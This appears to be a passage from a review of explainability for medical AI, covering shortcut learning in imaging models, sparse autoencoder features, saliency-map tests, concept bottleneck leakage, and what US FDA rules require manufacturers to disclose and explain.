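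Amann and colleagues also compare AI with laboratory tests. Doctors know the chemistry behind a blood test but can't explain why one patient's sample gave a particular value. Explaining how a system works in general is therefore different from explaining a single result. They think the general explanation may be enough for some uses, while riskier ones will regularly need both. A manufacturer could then sometimes study its model's features thoroughly without ever showing them to a doctor.

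Their legal conclusion was weaker than their ethical one. In 2020 they found that the MDR did not specifically require explainability, and that an FDA discussion paper asked for an "appropriate level of transparency" without mentioning explainability. They expected both to become more precise. Ankolekar writes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that European law now gives patients grounds to seek explanations but still doesn't specify what a meaningful one would be in clinical practice.

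### Shortcuts in X-ray and skin models

The imaginary pneumothorax detector has a real counterpart. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that another researcher had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not try to repair the network.

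Splitting the results by drain fully exposes this fault, but the dataset had no label for drains until the radiologist added one. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes a general problem in which the failures that matter to patients don't always match the information developers have recorded. But the radiologist found the drain without looking inside the network, so it is too strong to claim that a doctor can catch a shortcut only by seeing what the model used. Reading through the errors can be enough when the shortcut is visible and the reader is experienced.

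Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether they could have made the same discovery from the network's internals. They grouped the pneumothorax cases by how similar their activations were near the output and compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, a difference that a developer browsing the images would very likely notice. However, the method failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where metal implants, which made abnormal images much easier to classify, were about equally common in both groups (29% and 26%).

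*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a possible reason for such failures. Training pushes networks to discard variation irrelevant to the label, so images misclassified because of how a scanner produced them may not form a distinct group in the activations. A sparse autoencoder works from the same activations, so it might miss them too.

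Shortcuts are harder to find when every positive image comes from a different source than every negative one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers created such datasets by combining images of infected patients from publications and websites with older X-rays of other patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on a similar combination of 408 positive X-rays and a large American archive of negative ones. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

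Splitting the original test set by source could not have revealed the problem, because no source contained both infected and uninfected patients. Testing in new hospitals revealed it but not its cause. DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause with heat maps, which often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. The style of these letters differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the letters between positive and negative images, the predictions shifted significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, which is strong evidence that the networks relied on the letters.

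Heat maps can expose a shortcut that lies outside the lungs, where no sign of the disease should appear. The case for using features instead is strongest when the shortcut overlaps with the disease in the image, as a chest drain does.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing in a new hospital can be falsely reassuring. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If infected patients in both places were more often men, for example, a model could use sex as a shortcut and pass both tests. Simpler networks and a different labelling scheme did not close the performance gap, so they recommended better data instead of a change to the finished model. They concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their study supports using it to find out why a model fails, but testing on the Spanish X-rays first exposed the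 failure.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 study by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, used a method closer to naming features. The researchers audited five skin cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained image generators to alter a photo of a mole just enough to change the prediction, producing one version that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, independently compared thousands of these pairs and recorded the differences.

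Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists look for that too. But the classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photo. A heat map would be close to useless for detecting the influence of colour balance, which affects the whole image. Ordinary testing had already shown that all five performed unsatisfactorily on a set of photos new to them. A developer could also have measured colour balance with software and split the results by it, but would first have had to suspect that it mattered. The audit aimed to identify what the classifiers used, not to repair them.

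The audit by DeGrave and colleagues shows that doctors can describe a model's behaviour in medical terms and find unexpected cues in the process. It supports the general case for examining what models use, but supports the case for sparse features only indirectly, because it did not use sparse autoencoders.

### Faults traced to sparse features

*PSF-Med* tested nine models that answer questions about chest X-rays. It reworded 26,850 questions without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", and measured how often each model's answer flipped between yes and no. The flip rate ranged from 3% to 37% across the models.

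They then compared which features were active before and after rewording in 158 cases where one model, MedGemma 4B, had changed its answer. Feature 3818 stood out, with a strength of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" Further tests suggested that it tracked formal wording in general, not particular words. The model was more likely to answer no when the feature was strong. Undoing the feature's change restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases, so it was one of several causes.

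The researchers compared two repairs on questions about X-rays from a Boston hospital. They either switched the feature off for every question or rewrote every question to fit a fixed template.

| Repair | Answers that flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 switched off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Fixed question template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Switching off the feature prevented more flips, but the template prevented more for each point of accuracy lost, and a hospital could adopt the template without access to the model's internals. Subgroup testing by age, sex or scanner would probably have missed this fault, because it came from the wording of the question, not from the patient. An output test that reworded the questions did find it. The feature helped explain the fault and gave the developers a second way to reduce it.

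Ahsan and Wallace (2025) relied more on sparse features to discover the fault they investigated in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They ran hospital discharge summaries through two of Google's Gemma 2 language models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature for references to African Americans. It also activated on cocaine use and, in the smaller model, on gunshot wounds and incarceration.

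To check whether this association affected outputs, Ahsan and Wallace turned the feature up and asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a corresponding feature for white patients had little effect. The models also explained their answers, and none of the explanations mentioned race as a factor. This is good evidence for Metzger and colleagues' claim that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that its features reveal.

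Using the feature to correct the bias was much less successful. When the smaller model wrote imaginary case histories about cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Switching off the feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. Ahsan and Wallace then gave the models more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether they were at risk of a condition. Switching off all the race-related features they could identify had almost no effect here, while an instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of five comparisons.

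An output test also found the bias in these realistic tasks. When Ahsan and Wallace changed only the stated race in otherwise identical notes, the model's leaning towards yes or no shifted significantly in all five comparisons. Yet the race-related features contributed very little to the answers. A doctor with a feature-level explanation would have seen a small number next to race and might have been wrongly reassured. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex tasks race is spread across features that look purely clinical. That would be a serious problem for anyone using features to prove that a model does not rely on something.

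They also found that a feature's name can be wrong when the model is used on medical text. A public database had labelled one feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the discharge summaries it activated on heart valve replacements.

### Three different uses

Supporters often recommend several uses of features at once. Metzger and colleagues, for example, suggest displaying them in the patient's electronic record and using them for detailed audits and continued checks on models after deployment. Evidence for one of these uses does not necessarily support the others.

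A clinician with one patient and a few minutes has to trust that the features are named correctly. A large contribution from "chest drain" is easy to act on, because the radiologist can see the drain on the X-ray. Other features would be harder to act on. A doctor who learned that formal wording had pushed the answer towards no could ask again casually, but would then have two answers and no way to choose between them. None of the five fault-finding studies gave explanations to doctors who were making decisions about patients, and clinical trials would be needed to test whether such explanations help.

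Review before approval fits the evidence much better, because the people who found these faults had thousands of images or notes and enough time to follow up a suspicion. A reviewer in the same position could treat a feature called "chest drain" as a reason to request results with and without drains. The approval decision would then rest on those results, so a wrongly named feature would waste some effort but probably not put a patient at risk. The computing cost is also manageable. Metzger and colleagues estimate $1,000–4,000 to train one autoencoder for a large language model, and more than $10,000 to compare several designs. Access is a bigger obstacle. Several developers refused to share their full models for the skin cancer audit, but a regulator would be in a much stronger position to insist.

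The third use is to track features while a device is in service. Names matter less here, since a sudden change in feature 216 would be worth investigating even if nobody knew what it represented. The imaginary pneumothorax detector finds 95% of cases with a drain and 60% of those without. Suppose it moves from a ward where 80% of the pneumothorax patients have drains to an emergency department where 30% do. Its sensitivity would fall from 88% to about 70%. The drain feature would appear in fewer scans within days, possibly long before anyone had collected enough confirmed diagnoses to notice the missed cases.

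## The case for testing the outputs instead, and the case for interpretable models

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that is already trained. Heat maps and lists of sparse features are both post hoc. Two groups of critics think regulators should not rely on such explanations, but they disagree about the alternative. One group would accept a black box (a model whose workings nobody can follow) if trials show that it helps patients. The other would replace it with a model that people can follow directly. Both groups mostly had heat maps and similar methods in mind, so some of their objections may not apply to sparse features.

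### Medicine's own black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not require explanations for AI that it does not require for drugs, as long as careful tests show that the AI works. He argued from cases such as aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

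London also pointed out that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more lung cancer than the control group.

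London would limit each AI system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. Developers would test it on data from several settings, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. This would probably expose the imaginary pneumothorax detector's reliance on drains, but only if the trials included enough untreated patients.

Of the cases London discusses, the most awkward for supporters of explanation is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved lives. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. London replied that the network's ranking correctly predicted who was more likely to die under current practice, and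 would be wrong only if used to decide who needed care.

This objection applies fully to sparse features, because it holds even when the explanation is accurate. A display could correctly show that "asthma" lowered the score, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that asthma protects the patient. But the example also supports feature-level explanations, since a developer who saw that weight would know not to sell the network for deciding who gets intensive care.

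In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reject the comparison between AI and drugs. They think AI is more like a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because someone has to understand how it can fail. They also argue that regulators can use both testing and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and a developer could use explanations to discard an implausible model before starting one.

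A more basic problem is that few AI devices go through trials like those for drugs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, who share London's preference for testing, acknowledged this in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which does not usually require a clinical trial, and Lunde later found hardly any studies of patient outcomes. London's argument therefore supports much stricter testing than most manufacturers do now, and does not support a manufacturer that offers neither trials nor explanations.

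### Reasons to trust one answer

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can help people study a model in general but not decide whether to trust it about one patient. According to Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case, so they rely on unjustified intuition.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this mostly applies to images. A doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't know whether the model recognised a kidney. But a highlighted glucose value in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it matters. Named features would make an image more like a health record, if the names are accurate.

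Part of the objection would remain even if every feature were named perfectly. A radiologist who reads "pleural line, +1.2" can check that the line is there, but can't easily judge whether it should contribute 1.2. A feature list is more useful for rejecting an answer than for accepting one. "Chest drain, +2.2" is an obvious reason to doubt the answer, but a list of sensible findings may still accompany a wrong diagnosis.

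Babic and colleagues make a different criticism. In the methods they describe, a second, simpler algorithm learns to imitate the black box's outputs, and the user sees how the simpler algorithm reaches them. The black box may reach them differently, so the user gains only what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

This criticism applies less to sparse features. An autoencoder works from the model's own activations instead of imitating its answers, and if the model has a linear head, an engineer can calculate exactly what the features leave out. The criticism still applies to the features' names and to the estimates engineers need when more layers follow.

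Some of their other complaints apply more easily to feature-level explanations. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the explanation for a new patient will be understandable, and a tiny change to an image might produce a different explanation. They also warn that regulators might exclude the most accurate models by allowing only those that developers can explain reasonably well. A manufacturer can attach an autoencoder without changing its model, so requiring one would not reduce accuracy. But if regulators also set a limit on the unexplained remainder, some accurate models might not meet it.

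Babic and colleagues object to regulators making explanations a condition of approval, but not to researchers using them to generate hypotheses and improve a system. They would accept an engineer finding a "chest drain" feature and then retesting the model with and without drains.

### How heat maps performed in tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains the network should change completely, because a random network has learned nothing.

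Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. For some methods, the numbers changed, but the shape of the object remained visible enough to mislead someone looking at the map.

The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but could only guess on new ones, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the image. So a doctor can't judge a heat map by how sensible it looks, although these results do not rule out every method.

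Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. They scored how well each map marked the diseased area, with 1 being a perfect score. For comparison, they also scored networks trained specifically to find that area and a fixed map that averaged the marked areas from earlier patients, ignoring the current patient's X-ray.

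| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heat map | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Fixed average map | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only one method, XRAI, was significantly better than the fixed map, and it failed the random-weights test on both diseases. Guided BackProp passed that test in this study but had failed it in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, so the same test can give different results for the same method. The maps also varied between two separately trained networks with the same design. All eight methods failed at least one of the researchers' criteria.

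*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps with a human benchmark. The comparison covered seven methods and ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark on findings that were small or had complex shapes. A small pneumothorax fits both descriptions because it is often a thin sliver at the edge of the lung.

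However, a heat map can explain a model faithfully without locating the disease. If the pneumothorax detector relies on the drain, a faithful map should mark the drain, and it would score badly for missing the collapsed lung. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps were not designed to locate disease, but point out that researchers use them that way. The random-weights test is therefore stronger evidence against heat maps as explanations than the poor location scores.

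Newer heat maps are somewhat better, and sparse features can improve them. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) started from TransMM, a leading method for vision transformers, a type of neural network. For each patch of the image, Šula multiplied the strength of each sparse feature by its effect on the score and used the results to adjust the map. Three measures of faithfulness improved by 2% to 43% on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photos, which suggests that the features hold information about what drives the output. But these gains are relative to the older method and do not establish that the new maps are faithful enough for a hospital. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), a review, still describes post hoc explanations as unstable, of limited fidelity and insufficiently validated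 in clinics.

Features do not necessarily share the failures of heat maps, but it is worth putting them through the same tests. Wesp and colleagues have already tried random weights and found that the reconstruction score was almost the same for the trained and untrained networks. A good score is therefore no more reassuring than a sensible-looking heat map.

### Replacing the black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should instead build interpretable models, whose explanation is the calculation itself. A post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the same as the model and make the original unnecessary. If such explanations are wrong for one patient in ten and a doctor can't tell which patients those are, the doctor has little reason to trust any of the explanations.

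At least for data that come as a table of meaningful quantities, Rudin rejects the common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect such models in other fields. For any limited set of data, many different models will be almost equally accurate. If θ is a small tolerance, these are all the models f for which

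error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

Rudin calls the set of reasonably accurate models for a dataset the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to understand. The argument is plausible but not a proof, and even if a simple model exists, people may not be able to find it. Rudin admits that building interpretable models can take a lot of computing and expert time.

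X-rays are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin's solution is a network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the similarities. Given a photo of a bird, it might match the head and throat to those of a particular sparrow. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on, though harder to train.

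Rudin's criticisms of heat maps apply only partly to features. In one of her examples, a photo of a husky has almost the same heat map for "husky" as for "flute". A feature list would avoid this problem, because a linear head has different weights for each diagnosis. The same drain feature could contribute 2.2 to pneumothorax and almost nothing to pneumonia. But the list explains only the last step, not how the many earlier layers turned the pixels into a "chest drain" feature.

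Rudin suggests that regulators could ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require manufacturers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems more practical for medical imaging, where nobody yet knows how often the ban would apply.

Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin that post hoc explanations are a poor substitute for interpretable models, but they would accept a black box for diagnosis if it is more accurate. They would insist on an interpretable model for decisions that involve fairness, such as which patients get dialysis when machines are limited, even if that model is somewhat less accurate.

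### Predicting the findings first

A concept bottleneck model is probably the most direct alternative to sparse features. It first predicts a fixed list of findings that experts have chosen, then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where x is the image, g predicts the concepts and f predicts the diagnosis from them.

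Concept bottleneck models trained on 36,369 knee X-rays graded arthritis on a four-level scale using ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists also use. Their typical error was between 0.42 and 0.44 of a grade, depending on how they were trained, compared with 0.44 for a standard network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. On a harder task with 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model was wrong 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

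A radiologist can also correct the model. If the model reports a bone spur that is really an image artefact, the radiologist can change that value and the grade will update. In simulations, correcting concepts like this one improved accuracy substantially.

Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the ten concepts from the standard network after training, using a weighted sum of its activations for each one. The typical error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Sparse features may have the same problem, because they also come from a network that nobody trained to represent these findings. Unlike the weighted sums, the autoencoder is trained without labels, so there may be no feature for an important finding.

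Bottleneck models have the opposite weakness. Experts must choose and label the concepts in advance, so the list can't reveal an unexpected shortcut. In principle, the list can keep a shortcut out, because a model whose only inputs are signs of a collapsed lung should have no way to use a chest drain.

### Concepts that leak

In practice, a bottleneck model can pass along information about the drain, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the model gives "pleural line" a value between 0 and 1, and two X-rays show equally clear lines. If it outputs 0.97 for the X-ray with a drain and 0.81 for the one without, the next step can use the difference to detect the drain. The radiologist would see "pleural line: present" both times.

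Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated it on the same knee X-rays. They trained models with only one concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for that concept. A model that uses only the concept should not outperform that predictor.

| How the model learned | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
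|---|---|---|
| Both steps together | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Concepts first, then the grade from predicted concepts | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Each step separately, the grade from true concepts | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Models that learned both steps together predicted the grade better than the true values of all the concepts did, and they did almost as well with one concept as with ten. They must have been passing extra information about the grade through numbers labelled as findings such as bone spurs. Training each step separately largely avoided this. The 0.16 in the last row is encouraging because it suggests that most of the remaining error comes from recognising the findings rather than from the choice of concepts.

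In mathematical terms, a concept leaks information about the diagnosis when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and Y is the diagnosis. *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes one score for this kind of leakage and another for information about other concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no. Both 0.97 and 0.81 would then become 1, and this signal about the drain would disappear.

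*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a strict bottleneck then loses accuracy. Models that get their concepts automatically, without expert labels, still tend to perform worse than black boxes. The paper argues that some leakage is harmless if developers also train the model to answer correctly when a user has set all the concepts to their true values.

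That may be a sensible way to build an accurate model, but it weakens the claim that the concepts explain the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate but does not try to refute them, arguing that they apply to neural networks in general. For the pneumothorax detector, shortcuts are the main concern. A leaky concept could be more misleading than a feature list with a large remainder, because the list can at least show how much of the score is unexplained.

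### Putting the autoencoder inside the model

A manufacturer could combine the two approaches. Normally an autoencoder only reads the activation x, and the device calculates its score from x as before. The manufacturer could instead send the rebuilt activation x̂ to the linear head, so that the features become part of the calculation. The score would then be

logit = Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + w·b_dec + c

The unexplained remainder, w·ε, is gone, so in the earlier invented example the logit would fall from 1.8 to 1.5 and the probability from 0.86 to 0.82. The features would be the actual reasons for the score, rather than an approximation of them, because the device would have no other information to use. This largely answers the objection that post hoc explanations are not the model's real reasons, but only for the last step. If more layers followed the features, those layers would still be hard to interpret.

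This is a different model, however, so the manufacturer would have to test its accuracy again. The loss of accuracy might be small for a simple classifier, but rebuilt activations clearly made the report-writing models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested perform worse.

The names would also be no more reliable than before. A feature called "pleural line" might be stronger when a drain is present, as with a leaky concept, and the sum would still be exact. An engineer could check for this by comparing the feature's strength in X-rays with and without drains, matched for how clearly the line shows.

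## What US rules require manufacturers to disclose and explain

No federal statute or FDA regulation generally requires a medical device to explain its outputs. Manufacturers must disclose a good deal about their products, but most of what the FDA has written about explanation is nonbinding advice.

| Text | Legal force | Relevance to explaining an output |
|---|---|---|
| Cures Act exemption for decision support (2016) | Statute | Software qualifies only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations |
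| FDA regulations on labelling, public summaries and design | Binding | No general duty to explain |
| FDA guidance on decision support (January 2026) | Final, not binding | How software can qualify for the exemption |
| Transparency principles of the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA (2024) | Voluntary | Share the model's logic "when available" |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | Draft, not binding | Explain any visualisation the device displays |
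| Federal health-IT rule, HTI-1 (2024) | Binding on developers of certified health record software | Facts about the model, not about single outputs |

### The exemption for decision support software

American law comes closest to a duty to explain in a condition for escaping the device rules altogether. Under the Cures Act, decision support software is not a device if its manufacturer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

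1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or supports such recommendations.
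4. It enables those professionals to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when they decide about a patient.

FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The interpretation is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the statute. The FDA can also change its interpretation much more easily than Congress can change the law. The 2022 version of the guidance drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes of that size. It reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction, according to the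 version history in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

The hypothetical pneumothorax detector fails the first criterion because it analyses an X-ray. Software must meet all four criteria, so even a perfect explanation would not exempt the detector. The FDA applies the same reasoning to software that analyses pathology slides, photos of skin, heart waveforms or genetic sequences.

A program that reads the radiologist's written report on the same X-ray could be exempt. The FDA gives the example of software that summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, for the radiologist to review and finalise. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software unless it also analyses the image. A language model that reads reports may be just as opaque as a network that reads X-rays, so the exemption does not depend on how well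 people understand the product.

### What independent review involves

For the fourth criterion, the FDA mainly recommends that manufacturers disclose information about the product. The manufacturer should state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. It should also identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated, so that clinicians can judge whether the data resemble their own patients. The software's output should include relevant details about the patient and flag problems such as missing or corrupted data.

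The FDA also believes clinicians will understand an individual recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to criteria in a guideline. It also warns against overloading clinicians with information.

The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency is also concerned about automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people have to act quickly. A program that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even if it never analyses an image or a waveform. Adding a list of features to the alarm would not change that, because the clinician would still lack the time to review it.

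### Would a feature list be enough?

Suppose a company sells a language model that reads the clinic notes of people with stable heart failure and suggests options for follow-up over the next few months. Next to each suggestion, the model lists the features that contributed most, such as "leg swelling" and "missed appointments". The task is not urgent, and the model reads only text.

In a similar example from the FDA, software reads a patient's records, including the findings of a mammography report, and lists follow-up options. The manufacturer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clearly described its purpose, users and outputs in the labelling. The FDA still considers it a device, because clinicians cannot tell which information it takes from the records, are told too little about the training and validation data, and are told nothing about the "key variables" behind its recommendations.

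A feature list addresses the missing key variables, but only if it shows contributions and not just which features were active.

A feature-level explanation would not by itself show clinicians which information the model took from the records. A feature labeled "leg swelling" might come from today's note, a note three years old, or the sentence "no leg swelling". The company could fix much of this by linking each feature to the passages that activated it, so that clinicians could check them. Ordinary documentation would have to supply the missing facts about training and validation data.

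Feature names are a harder problem. The FDA expects clinicians to be able to independently understand the information on which a recommendation is based, and a wrongly named feature, like the "vehicle maintenance" one that activated on heart valve replacements, would mislead them. The FDA also wants the inputs behind a recommendation to include all material information. A feature list could leave out race, which influenced the answers in Ahsan and Wallace's realistic tasks but barely registered in the race-related features.

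So a bare list of active features would probably fail. A short list of feature contributions, with links to the notes, tested feature names and full documentation of the data, has a reasonable chance of passing. Other designs could pass more easily. For instance, the FDA accepts a tool that suggests treatments for kidney failure by matching the patient's details to published guidelines and shows how they match. Clinicians can review that reasoning without understanding a model's activations.

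The exemption also gives manufacturers an incentive to make the feature list convincing, whether or not it is faithful. If the list satisfies the criterion, the software is not a device, so no FDA reviewer will check that the list is faithful before the software goes on sale. An inaccurate list could therefore do more harm here than in a product that the FDA reviews.

### Predictive tools in health records

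HTI-1 may still cover a tool that falls outside the device rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, the federal office that runs the certification programme for electronic health record software, released the rule in January 2024. FDA's *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* refers to it as part of the wider discussion of algorithm transparency.

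HTI-1 requires a developer of certified health record software to give users access to 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about any predictive tool it supplies. They cover the tool's purpose, its training data, and how the developer tested it for validity and fairness and will maintain it. The attributes describe the tool in general, and a developer can supply all of them without explaining a recommendation for any one patient.

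Features could still make some of these answers more accurate. The developer has to disclose whether the tool uses characteristics such as race as inputs. A language model that reads clinical notes may pick up a patient's race from the text even if it has no separate input for it. A developer who searched for features related to race, as Ahsan and Wallace did, might find that a simple "no" would be misleading.

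In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. If the removal takes effect, the heart failure tool could be exempt from both FDA review and the duty to supply source attributes.

### What binds the maker of a device

A manufacturer whose software is a device must follow the FDA's labelling regulations. For a prescription device, the labelling must contain enough information for a licensed practitioner to use it safely and for its intended purpose. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA suggests that manufacturers could meet this requirement with clear information about the model, its performance and how it fits into the device.

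Other regulations cover public summaries of devices. A 510(k) summary must be detailed enough for readers to understand why the FDA found the device equivalent to an earlier one. For devices that go through premarket approval, the FDA publishes a detailed summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness. Neither regulation requires an explanation of how a model reached a particular result.

The FDA can also set special controls, which are binding conditions for one type of device. On 30 November 2026 it published final orders setting these controls for two types of software, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One type analyses images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a tiny camera. Its controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

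The special controls for software that flags urgent scans, in 21 CFR 892.2080, would probably apply to the pneumothorax detector. They require the labelling to summarise test results split by relevant confounders, such as disease stage and imaging equipment. Chest drains are a very relevant confounder here, but the regulation does not mention them, so results would be split by whether a drain was present only if the manufacturer or a reviewer thought of it. Features could help the manufacturer choose which confounders to test, but the labelling would contain the test results and not the features.

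### Logic "when available"

The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA, the British regulator, defined transparency and explainability in 2024. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device reaches its audiences clearly, "including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic". Logic means information about how the device arrived at a result. Explainability is the degree to which that logic "can be explained in a way that a person can understand".

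These definitions make explanation part of transparency, which many disclosure rules do not. But the principles are voluntary, and the regulators recommend sharing a model's logic only "when this information is available and easily understood".

It is debatable when a neural network's logic counts as available. If the pneumothorax detector has a linear head and an autoencoder, the manufacturer can calculate how much each feature contributes to the score. These contributions are information about how the device reached its result, although they cover only the last step. A manufacturer that never trains an autoencoder could reply that it has no such information, and the regulators do not ask it to create any. The requirement that the logic be easy to understand would be harder to meet, especially if two dozen drain features each make a small contribution.

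The FDA and its partners also recommend telling users about known biases and failure modes, and they suggest on-screen warnings when certain inputs or outputs appear. When the drain features are strong, a manufacturer could use them to trigger a warning that the detector raises more false alarms in patients with drains. The radiologist would then see a sentence they could act on instead of a column of numbers. But a separate program trained to find drains could trigger the same warning and would probably be easier to test.

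### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

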